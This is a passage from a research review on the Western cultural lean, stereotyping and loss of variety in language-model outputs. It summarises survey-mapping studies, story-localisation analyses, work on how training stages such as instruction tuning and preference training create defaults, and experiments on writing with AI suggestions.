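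To place a model on the map, Tao and colleagues first standardised its ten answers by subtracting the average human answer from each and dividing by the typical spread. They then combined the results into two numbers, using weights from principal component analysis, a method that finds the combinations on which people differ most. After rescaling, these two numbers are the model's coordinates, and its distance from a country is measured in a straight line. For example, a model at (3, 1) is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6 units, from a country at (0, −1). The two coordinates capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so neighbours on the map can still differ considerably in their answers.

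By 2024 the study covered five OpenAI models and 107 countries and territories. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o, for example, was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

### The Western lean in newer models

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, four Chinese models and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers. The ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map were all in its self-expression half. The other two were Llama 3.1 8B, which refused to answer about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, which refused to answer about national pride. Without a valid position for AceGPT, the study can't show whether training on Arabic text moved it closer to Arab countries.

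The exact positions are much less certain than the general lean. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model, Mistral-7B, by up to 2.4 units. That is as far as GPT-4o was from Claude Sonnet 4.6 under neutral instructions. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated:

noise ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across wordings) / spread between models

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. Its denominator is the spread between models, not between countries, so the ratio could be very high even if all 12 models gave nearly the same, obviously Western answer with small variations. The result is a good reason to distrust rankings of which model is more Western, but it does little to weaken the finding that the models share a Western lean.

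Evidence on whether Chinese models differ is mixed. China's government requires domestic models to embed socialist values, yet *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that both Chinese and American models answered more like American participants on the World Values Survey and a questionnaire about morality. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) tested models in their "native" languages with statements from debates and found that Alibaba's Qwen was close to Chinese values on every dimension measured, while DeepSeek's low acceptance of hierarchy was closer to that of the United States. Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English, which may explain part of the disagreement, but the studies also used different questions and models.

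### A default or a stereotype

A user who doesn't want a Western default can name a country. Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer first as an average human being, then as someone born and living in a given country. Naming the country reduced the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and those of the country's people from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But there was no improvement for 29% of countries, and for Finland the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

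Durmus and colleagues found that a model underrepresented a conservative view by default and overrepresented it when asked to answer as a Russian. About 31% of Russians, and about the same share of Americans, said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model chose that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked how someone from Russia would respond. Its explanation for the Russian response cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. With the Russian prompt, it chose "morally acceptable" 0.5% of the time, compared with 42.1% of actual Russians.

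A user who gives no cultural cue gets a default that suits some countries better than others, and one who gives a cue may get a stereotype. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) shows that missing knowledge is only part of the cause. GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

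Researchers compared questions in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali with English versions that began by stating where the user lived. Accuracy was usually more than 10 percentage points higher when the prompt named the country. Adding one local word, such as the name of a dish or currency, closed much of the gap, so real requests that mention local details may not need to name a country.

Naming the country also made stories slightly more alike. Across 24 story prompts, the average similarity between a model's stories rose from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o and from 0.337 to 0.368 for Google's Gemma 2 9B. A language model also judged the stories to be more stereotypical, which is weaker evidence than judgments by people from those countries. The dilemma is therefore mild for pumpkins, where knowing the country is enough to determine the answer, and much more serious for moral questions on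 which people within a country disagree.

### Local names in a shared story

Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, distinguish two ways a model can adapt a story to a culture. It can put local names, foods and places into a generic plot, or it can change the plot, values and themes as well. They asked five models to write stories in English for children of 193 nationalities on 125 topics, such as honesty and corruption. Each model wrote five stories for each combination of topic and nationality, or 120,625 in total.

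The first step was to find the words that mark a nationality. Bhatt and colleagues scored every word w for each nationality c by normalised pointwise mutual information, which in its standard form is:

score(w, c) = log[P(w, c) / (P(w) · P(c))] / −log P(w, c)

Here P(w, c) is the probability that the word and the nationality occur together. The score is 0 if the word is no more common in that nationality's stories than expected by chance, and it approaches 1 if the two appear only together. For example, "cricket" would score high for India, and "school" near 0 for every country.

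Next, they trained a classifier to identify the nationality from the story. For GPT-4o mini, it scored 0.968 out of 1, where guessing would score 0.005. They then replaced the highest-scoring words with an identical mask, hiding more of the vocabulary each time, until the classifier did no better than guessing. This required hiding 11% of the vocabulary for GPT-4o mini and between 9% and 17% across the five models. Hiding random words lowered the classifier's score more slowly.

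Finally, they measured how similar the remaining text was. One measure divides the number of four-word sequences that two stories share by the number of distinct four-word sequences across the two. The table gives the averages for pairs of GPT-4o mini stories on the same topic.

| Text compared | Different nationalities | Same nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Original stories | 1.61% | 2.17% |
| Cultural markers masked | 2.06% | 2.47% |
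| Random words masked | 0.80% | 2.24% |

Masking the markers made stories for different nationalities 28% more similar on this measure. Stories for all 193 nationalities introduced a young boy in the same words but with a different name, such as Timmy for America, Liwei for China and Arjun for India. Stories for 58 nationalities repeated a phrase about a child who loved to play baseball, cricket, hockey or soccer, depending on the country.

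This is the clearest test so far of flattening by surface markers, but it doesn't show that the stories were otherwise identical. Two stories for different nationalities still shared only about 2% of their four-word sequences, though this strict measure would miss the same plot told in other words. The classifier learned from unmasked stories, so it may have relied on names and missed subtler differences that another classifier could have found in the masked text. Masked stories for the same nationality were still more alike than those for different nationalities, so some differences clearly remained.

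The random-masking comparison probably overstates the effect, too. Hiding different random words in each country's stories breaks up phrases that the stories share, which would explain why similarity halved between nationalities but not within them. The comparison with the original stories is fairer. The study also included no stories by human authors, who might use a similar formula if asked to write 193 versions of a children's story about honesty.

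Bhatt and colleagues tested whether the markers were stereotypes by comparing them with SeeGULL, an earlier dataset in which people living in each country had judged candidate stereotypes and rated how offensive they were. Few markers matched. For GPT-4o mini, the highest share was 1.9%, for Australia. Sixty-one countries had at least one match. The matching words were neutral or inoffensive on average in 42 of them and offensive in the other 19, which were mostly in Africa and West Asia.

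The offensive examples include "violent" for Syria and "beggar" for Bangladesh. According to the paper's summary, markers from 19 countries are offensive on average, but that average covers only the few words that matched. The regional raters never saw the stories, and a word list can't show whether a story called Syrians violent or had a Syrian child turn away from something violent.

In *TALES*, Bhagat, Dave and colleagues (2025) asked 108 annotators from 71 regions of India to judge whole stories from six models. The annotators knew their local culture and, between them, 14 languages. They found misrepresentations in 88% of the stories. Errors were more common in languages with less available training text and in stories set on the edges of cities. The 88% includes stories with any kind of error, so it doesn't measure how serious the errors were. Surveys and word lists can miss these errors,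 and a judge who doesn't know the region might miss them too.

### Told a profile, or left to infer one

A chatbot with memory may store its users' age, education and occupation as well as where they live. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how models use such information. They took 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey and had seven models answer 55 of its questions under three conditions. The models received either no information about the person, a profile with attributes such as age, education and continent, or a conversation of up to five turns in which another model, playing that person, asked for career or investment advice.

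Accuracy was the average correlation between a model's answers and the person's own. To measure stereotyping, Zhong and colleagues found the typical answers of each group the person belonged to, using the median for each question. The homogenisation rate is the share of people for whom:

distance(model's answers, group's typical answers) < distance(person's own answers, group's typical answers)

Suppose a group's typical answers to three questions are 5, 5 and 5, and one member answered 9, 2 and 5. Her distance from the group is √(4² + 3²) = 5. If the model answers 6, 4 and 5 for her, its distance is 1.4, and she counts as homogenised because the model's answers are closer to the group's than hers are. When the researchers replaced the model's answers with another member's real answers, the homogenisation rate was about 50%, which they took as the human baseline.

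| Model | Accuracy: no profile | Accuracy: profile | Homogenisation: profile | Homogenisation: conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
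| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% | 32.4% |

A model can have a high rate without using the person's group, because bland answers near the middle of every scale would also be close to most groups' typical answers. To test for this, Zhong and colleagues ran a permutation test, shuffling the group labels among the 1,000 people 10,000 times and recalculating the rate each time. If the model were merely bland, shuffling would make little difference. For five of the seven models, the real rate was higher than at least 95% of the shuffled rates on all six attributes tested.

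The test shows that the groups matter, but it doesn't measure how much. Qwen2.5 7B and QwQ-32B had similar rates, 69.4% and 66.9%. Yet QwQ-32B's rate was on average 8.1 standard deviations above the shuffled rates, while Qwen2.5 7B's was only 1.7 above. Much of Qwen2.5 7B's rate therefore probably reflects bland answers.

Profiles improved accuracy for the same five models. Accuracy and sameness rose together because someone who knows only a few facts about a stranger will usually make the smallest errors by guessing what similar people tend to answer. A statistician who did this for everyone would have a homogenisation rate near 100%. The 50% baseline describes a randomly chosen member of the group, so it is a poor standard for judging such guesses. Zhong and colleagues reply that Qwen2.5 7B homogenised most people even though the profile made it less accurate, so minimising error can't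 be the whole explanation. This is a fair point, but it rests on one model, for which the permutation test was weak.

In both pairs of models, the larger model homogenised more. The rate rose from 28% to 55% between the two Llama models and from 69% to 83% between the two Qwen models. The larger model in each pair was also more accurate with a profile, but less accurate without one. Two pairs are too few to establish a rule about size.

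Conversation lowered the rate for every model, but answers that moved away from the group's didn't necessarily fit the individual better. With a conversation, GPT-5.1's accuracy was 0.539 for career advice and 0.574 for investment advice, below the 0.584 it achieved with no information about the person. This may be because the users were simulated. A model had invented their conversations from the same profiles, so the conversations contained little real evidence of anyone's values. In a check with 80 real conversations, answers from three of four models also moved further from the group's, but the check didn't measure accuracy.

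### What artists noticed

*Exploring Normativity in Stable Diffusion* (Dutoit and Caramiaux, 2026) bears on whether users notice any of this. The researchers watched 14 illustrators, designers and other visual practitioners in Western Europe make pictures with Stable Diffusion. None had much experience with such tools. The two tasks were to illustrate a recording of a hike and a news story about a man in his 40s who visited every US national park with his grandmother, who was in her 90s.

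The artists noticed recurring stereotypes and compositions, and one participant described the style as Western and middle class. With short prompts, the generator gave the grandmother white hair, glasses and a cane. Longer prompts didn't reliably override the defaults, even when they included clear cues. The generator often left out the grandson or made him as old as his grandmother.

Some participants changed their idea to suit the tool, for example by asking for a conventional family portrait, while others gave up their idea and refined whatever appeared first. One participant doubted that the tool had needed any help. More practised users might have got the picture they wanted. The interviewers also asked directly about neutrality and freedom of expression, which may have prompted some of the complaints. The compromises still matter when counting outputs, because a finished picture doesn't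 show what its maker first wanted.

### Nations are not cultures

Most of these studies use countries as stand-ins for cultures, but a country's average can describe almost none of its people. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that country-level figures hide disagreement within a country. Their method does keep the share of people who chose each option, but if a country is split evenly on a yes-or-no question, a citizen with a firm opinion has a similarity of only 0.44 to their own country.

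A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will poorly match any population that is divided on the question. Part of a low similarity score can therefore come from the model's lack of variety rather than from different values. This doesn't explain the Western lean, though, because Americans disagree with one another too. They were almost evenly split on democracy and the economy, and the model's answers were still much closer to theirs than to those of Russians.

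*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) groups World Values Survey respondents by their values instead of averaging them by country. It finds five types, and countries contain a mixture of them. Current models are closest to the smallest type, which the paper calls the "Dynamic Challenger" and which includes 10.5% of respondents. The largest type includes 37.1%. A different grouping method might give different types and shares.

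This evidence suggests that models resemble a minority spread across countries rather than a particular nation, so the objection revises the finding more than it refutes it. The objection also complicates the choice between a default and a stereotype, because the default may suit a Jordanian in that minority better than an answer tailored to the average Jordanian.

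## Where defaults arise in training

Surveys and repeated sampling can show that a finished model has a default, but not where the default came from. To trace its origin, researchers need checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) and preferably the training data. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish neither for their main commercial models, so most of the evidence comes from a few open model families, especially OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Tülu 3, which builds on Meta's Llama 3.1.

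These model families go through pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training, often followed by reinforcement learning that rewards answers software can check, such as solutions to maths problems. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Researchers have blamed narrow defaults on raters' taste for familiar text, on pretraining, and on a small number of post-training examples.

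### Raters who prefer familiar text

Mode collapse is a model's concentration on a few answers when many are acceptable. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces it to preference data, arguing that raters tend to choose the more familiar of two equally good answers. The paper calls this typicality bias and relates it to findings in psychology that people like things they have met before and think better of text that is easy to process. If this is right, preference training would reduce variety even if it worked perfectly.

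Their measure of an answer's familiarity is the probability that the model gave it before preference training. For a prompt x and an answer y, they write the reward that raters' choices imply as:

reward(x, y) = quality(x, y) + α · log P₀(y | x)

Here P₀ is the earlier model's probability, and α is the strength of the bias. (A further term depends only on the prompt and cancels out.) Preference training looks for new probabilities P that earn a high reward without moving too far from the old ones. It maximises:

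average reward − β · Σ P(y | x) · log[P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)], summed over all answers y

The sum measures how far the new distribution is from the old one, and β sets the penalty for that distance. The best solution multiplies each old probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The familiarity term in the reward contributes exp((α/β) · log P₀), which is P₀ raised to the power α/β. Multiplying that by the original P₀ gives:

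P(y | x) ∝ P₀(y | x)^γ · exp(quality(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". γ is 1 if raters have no bias and greater than 1 if they have any bias towards familiar text. When all the answers are equally good, the quality factor is the same for each and cancels, leaving only the old probabilities raised to a power greater than 1.

Suppose a model compares time to a river in 50% of its answers, a thief in 30% and a candle in 20%, and α is twice β, so γ is 3. Cubing the shares gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their total, 0.16, gives new shares of 78%, 17% and 5%. The chance that two users get the same metaphor rises from 38% to 64%, even though no rater thought the candle was a worse metaphor.

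Zhang and colleagues tested whether raters have the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, to see whether the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability also got the higher helpfulness rating. It did so more often than chance, with an estimated α of 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another, both clearly above zero. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when its probability advantage over its rival was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below.

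*Verbalized Sampling* also reports a broader check on four preference datasets. Five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the other in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one dataset, so the pattern isn't limited to human raters.

Raters may have had good reasons for some of these choices, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more predictable. The regression can't separate a preference for familiar wording from a preference for clear writing.

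The estimate of α also can't be converted directly into an exponent, because the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer, while the regression used the average log-probability per token. If raters respond to that average, then for a 100-token answer and a β of 0.1, the exponent would be 1 + 0.57/(0.1 × 100), or about 1.06. That is far from 3, so the derivation supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

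In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of small models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, from the base model through post-training. They measured how well a base model from the other family could predict each checkpoint's short stories. By this measure, most of the change came during instruction tuning, before the models saw any preference data. Instruction tuning made OLMo 2's stories 9.2% less surprising per token and Zephyr's 24.9% less. After preference training, these reductions shrank to 7.0% and 24.0%.

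The same experiment tested the models as judges, which matters because developers increasingly use models to rate answers. If post-training made models favor predictable writing, the trained judges should have chosen predictable stories more often than their base models did. When the researchers asked which of two stories was better, the preference for predictable stories grew by less than one percentage point in every trained judge. The experiment used only ten story prompts, so it can't rule out growth of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

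### Preferences that predate post-training

If stories become predictable during instruction tuning, the cause is either the example answers or preferences the base model already had, which the tuning brings out. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue for the second explanation. They first gave OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models the 100 requests from the *Artificial Hivemind* study and collected 50 answers per request after each stage of post-training. The table shows the average cosine similarity between a model's answers to the same request.

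| Model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that the answers had already converged after instruction tuning. This conclusion fits OLMo better than Tülu. In Schaeffer and colleagues' comparison, answers that expressed different ideas for the same prompt had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. If that range applies here, the Tülu models' answers were still fairly varied after instruction tuning, and preference training caused most of the later similarity. However, the requests that produced the most similar answers after instruction tuning generally also did so at later stages, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99.

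The more revealing experiments changed the training data. Fortier and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 ordinary instructions and answers plus 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors were about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope), and the researchers left out comparisons they expected the model to favour, such as rivers. The trained model still had clear favourites for most topics, including a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia. It had learned the form of a metaphor from the 30 examples, but not these preferences.

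The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic and trained the model again. When the added metaphor used the comparison the model already made most often, that comparison rose to 48–92% of outputs, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common comparison, that comparison appeared in only 1–12% of outputs. The model did not learn implausible food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, even though the test used exactly the same request as the training example.

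In a further test that covered only the topic of time, however, the model began to produce the sandwich metaphor after training on five to seven copies of it. Each training run also went through the data about 14 times, so the model trained on even a single copy repeatedly. The paper's conclusion that instruction tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one is therefore too strong. Its results show that introducing a new preference takes many more examples than amplifying an existing one.

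Base models can also show narrow preferences without any further training. When Fortier and colleagues asked base models to complete a plain sentence about a topic, the comparisons varied widely. But when they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same sentence to imitate a chatbot, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo 3 compared it to a thief in 85% and Qwen3 in 76%.

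A base model's favourite metaphor for time depended on the prompt. When the researchers put three well-known metaphors before the request, 82% of the answers used a river. With three less conventional metaphors, 27% did, and the rest were spread over many comparisons. A base model therefore has several possible defaults, and post-training can change which one appears. With the chatbot prompt, the OLMo 3 7B base model favoured the thief, but the paper's sample answers from all its later training stages use a river.

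This complicates the typicality argument. Raising probabilities to a power widens the gap between answers but never changes their order, so it can't by itself change the preferred answer from "thief" to "river". Either the raters judged "river" to be better, or instruction tuning changed the order first, or the base model would already have preferred "river" if prompted in the format used for the later stages.

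### Lighthouses in a few thousand stories

Some defaults, unlike the river as a metaphor for time, are unusual in human writing. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a 7B version of OLMo that reasons before answering. They gave each model five versions of a bare request such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. At least one word from a set of 11 appeared in 88.3% of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2%, the word "keeper" in 48.1%, and a character called Elias in 26.5%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

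Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source by comparing word rates in the generated stories, 2,700 contemporary novels, and OLMo 3's public training data. A classifier identified the fiction in the training data, with some errors. The table gives occurrences per million words for five of the 11 words.

| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
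|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| mayor | 198 | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 |
| baker | 161 | 20 | 10.6 | 11.9 |

Elias is about 900 times as common in the generated stories as in the novels. The post-training data come closer, but even there only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contain any of the 11 words. The words become more common in later stages:

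| Post-training stage | Stories | Stories with any of the 11 words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| Preference training | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

(The counts by stage add up to 3,010, slightly below the paper's total.) Hamilton and Mimno take this as evidence that a small dataset can have a disproportionate effect when a powerful training method uses it. They suggest a possible reason, which they leave for others to test. Much of the other post-training fiction consists of fan fiction about copyrighted characters, crude humour and adult content. If the rest of post-training teaches a model to avoid these, gentle stories about lighthouse keepers may be among the few it has left.

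The rising share suggests, but doesn't establish, that preference training rewards lighthouses. In each pair of answers, the researchers counted only the preferred one. If the rejected stories mention lighthouses just as often, training on the pairs would not teach the model to favour lighthouses. The researchers also did not retrain OLMo without the 3,053 stories to see whether Elias would disappear.

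Other evidence suggests that the names are somewhat interchangeable. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) found that Elara and Elias recurred in stories from 20 models. When they banned the most common names, the models repeatedly used other names instead. A few thousand stories might therefore explain why the dominant name is Elias, but not why one name dominates.

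### Models that can describe variety but not produce it

Post-training might erase a model's knowledge of less common answers, or leave the knowledge intact while making the answers rare. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this with simple targets. They told GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and repeated the request 200 times. It chose A every time. When they reversed the percentages, it chose B every time. When they asked it in a single request to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

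Jang and colleagues scored such results using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. For example, the distance between a 100/0 split and a 70/30 split is 0.30. Across five targets, GPT-4o's average distance from the target was 0.52 when it picked one answer at a time and 0.03 when it described the distribution.

The second figure may reflect little more than copying, because the prompt stated the distribution. A test with 100 questions from US opinion surveys is more informative, because GPT-4o had to supply the distribution itself. The usual method, which has a model answer as many different imagined people and adds up the results, gave totals that differed from the real survey answers by 0.46 on average. The difference was 0.22 when the model estimated the whole distribution in one request. GPT-4o could therefore describe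 the range of opinion more accurately than its individual answers reproduced it, though its estimates were still some way off.

Raising the temperature can't easily restore the missing answers. For some targets, GPT-4o gave its top answer so much probability that a 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17, and the API allows at most 2. Forbidding the most common answer doesn't help much either. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model gave 42 in 78% of trials. When the prompt ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%, much as the story models replaced one frequent name with another.

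In OLMo 2, the failure grew with each stage of post-training. The average distance rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after instruction tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. A Mistral model was also much worse than its base version (0.45 compared with 0.20), though its developers describe instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning from human feedback. So preference ratings don't seem to be necessary for the failure.

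Two further tests separate the effect of post-training from that of training in general. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had much more pretraining on non-instruction data, sampled as well as the original base model. Jang and colleagues also took the difference in weights between the base and instruction-tuned versions of a Qwen2.5 model and added varying amounts of it to the base model. The more they added, the worse the model sampled, and at 125% it sampled worse than the released instruction-tuned model. Because the prompt stayed the same, the change in weights must have caused the decline.

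Even the base models sampled poorly, and all three that the researchers tested failed on both targets with five options. This fits Fortier and colleagues' view that post-training amplifies an existing tendency. It also explains why verbalised sampling, Zhang and colleagues' remedy of asking for several answers with their probabilities, might recover some of the lost variety.

### No single stage is always to blame

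Researchers disagree about which training stage produces defaults partly because they study different data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares three kinds of OLMo 3 model built from the same base model. The Think model learns to reason at length before answering, the Instruct model answers directly, and the RL-Zero models skip both instruction tuning and preference training. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored, measured with embeddings and averaged over 15 tasks.

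| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

Think's instruction-tuning examples came from two other models, while Instruct's came from a broader mix of sources. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that imitating only two models caused Think's sharper early loss of variety, which left little for preference training to remove. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data sources, because Instruct's tuning started from the tuned Think model and recovered some of the variety that model had lost.

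Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. In over 97% of comparisons, a language model rated stories from the finished Think and Instruct models above the base model's. The RL-Zero versions kept almost all of the base model's variety in stories, but won only about half of their comparisons. On tasks with checkable answers, part of the loss came from removing mistakes, and how much varied by task. Among correct answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on one of the programming tests.

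A model's opinions depend on the data in a similar way. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same Llama 3 model on two instruction datasets and asked it about immigration. Training on real chatbot conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points. Training on a synthetic set of tasks barely changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 15 points. Preference training on a standard dataset usually had smaller effects, although one method raised support for climate action by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small effects to pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers express much the same values. When they built pairs with clearly different values, preference training changed the model's stances.

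Results for other biases are just as mixed. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that, across OLMo checkpoints, age bias in hiring worsened during instruction tuning and hardly changed afterwards. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that a bias towards harmless options appeared in OLMo 3.1 Instruct during preference training, but never in OLMo 3 Think, whose preference data ranked reasoning instead of conduct. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that instruction tuning can even leave a model's answers too varied, depending on the model and the dataset.

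The three explanations all allow a small preference to become a large one during post-training, but they conflict over where the preference starts. Experiments by Fortier and colleagues make pretraining the likely source of the preference for the river, though the word counts make that origin unlikely for Elias. Raters' taste for familiar text could strengthen either preference, but it would not by itself explain the choice of a name that is rare in human writing.

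### Why frequency doesn't predict the default

Models don't always favour what is most common in their training data. In OLMo's post-training fiction, "mayor" is nearly three times as common as "lighthouse", yet in the generated stories "lighthouse" is 15 times as common as "mayor". Fortier and colleagues' preliminary analysis likewise found that how often a comparison appears in pretraining text doesn't predict whether a model will favour it.

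Frequency does help predict stereotypes in a different kind of test. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints on sentence pairs such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". A model shows the stereotype if it gives the first sentence a higher probability. In OLMo 2 1B, most of this bias appeared in the first 7% of pretraining. It was stronger for pairs whose stereotypical words occurred together more often in the training text. Post-training largely preserved both the bias and its link to how often the words occurred together.

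Yahia and colleagues also checked whether post-training changed how the models produce the bias. They added noise to the model's representation of the group word, such as "Italy", which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype. Putting back the original internal activity at certain points restored the preference. In the post-trained model, activity copied from the base model worked about as well as the post-trained model's own, which suggests that both models represent the stereotype in much the same way.

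These results can be compatible with the lighthouse findings because the tests measure different things. The sentence tests compare two given words, such as "lazy" and "diligent", and frequency shifts the odds between them. A prompt like "Write a story" has countless possible answers, and repeated sampling shows which few the model favours. A stereotype that training text makes only slightly more probable could become a strong default in stories, but the sentence tests don't measure that.

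Word counts also leave out context. The rate of "lighthouse" covers every kind of fiction, but the default depends on what follows a bare request for a story. Few novels follow such a request, so a word could be rare in fiction overall but common after one. Hamilton and Mimno's counts don't separate stories by type of request, so this remains possible.

Chance in training also affects a model's defaults. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets their initial weights and the order of their training data. On one set of sentence pairs, overall bias scores varied by only 4 percentage points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19. Some of that spread may be noise in the test. They also found that removing Reddit text from the training data reduced gender bias on both of their test sets, but racial bias rose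 on one and fell on the other.

Even when a model's training data is open, a default can come from a closed model. The Think version of OLMo 3 learned from answers by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and the Instruct version learned partly from OpenAI's GPT models. If those models already favoured Elias, OLMo may have learned that preference from them, and the original cause would lie in data that outsiders can't inspect. Hamilton and Mimno can only infer a source for Claude, Gemini and GPT from the resemblance between those models' stories and OLMo's.

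## Experiments with people who write with AI

A few thousand training stories may explain why a model writes about lighthouses, but users can still cut the lighthouse or rename a character called Elias. Experiments test how much of a model's default remains after people judge and edit its output. Researchers have some participants write with a language model and others without one, then compare the results.

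These experiments randomly assign people to write with or without a model. If people chose, those who used the model might be less confident writers, or people in a hurry, whose texts would have been alike anyway. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in such traits, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the model. Studies of published text, such as the analysis of more than 880,000 texts that Nature Asia describes, cover far more writing but can't control who used a model.

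A single essay can't show a loss of variety, so researchers measure how similar texts on the same topic are to one another, then compare the average for texts written with AI with the average for texts written without it. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes earlier work that attributed the similarity of AI-assisted texts to a model suggesting similar ideas to different users.

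### Indian and American writers

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to do research tasks. Each participant wrote four English texts of at least 50 words each. Three were about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. They could accept a suggestion by pressing Tab or ignore it by typing on.

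The researchers compared embeddings of texts on the same topic. The average cosine similarity between an Indian's text and an American's was 0.48 when neither had AI suggestions and 0.54 when both did. The difference between these averages, divided by the typical spread of individual scores, was 0.44, a measure called Cohen's d. If the scores follow bell curves, a random pair of texts written with suggestions would be more alike than a random pair written without them about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if suggestions made no difference.

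| Texts compared | Who had suggestions | Rise in similarity (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Indian and Indian | Both writers | 0.26 |
| American and American | Both writers | 0.33 |
| Indian and American | Both writers | 0.44 |
| Indian and American | Only the Indian | 0.22 |
| Indian and American | Only the American | 0.12 |

AI suggestions moved Indian texts towards Americans' unaided writing (0.22) more than they moved American texts towards Indians' (0.12). Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Indian writing drifted towards American style.

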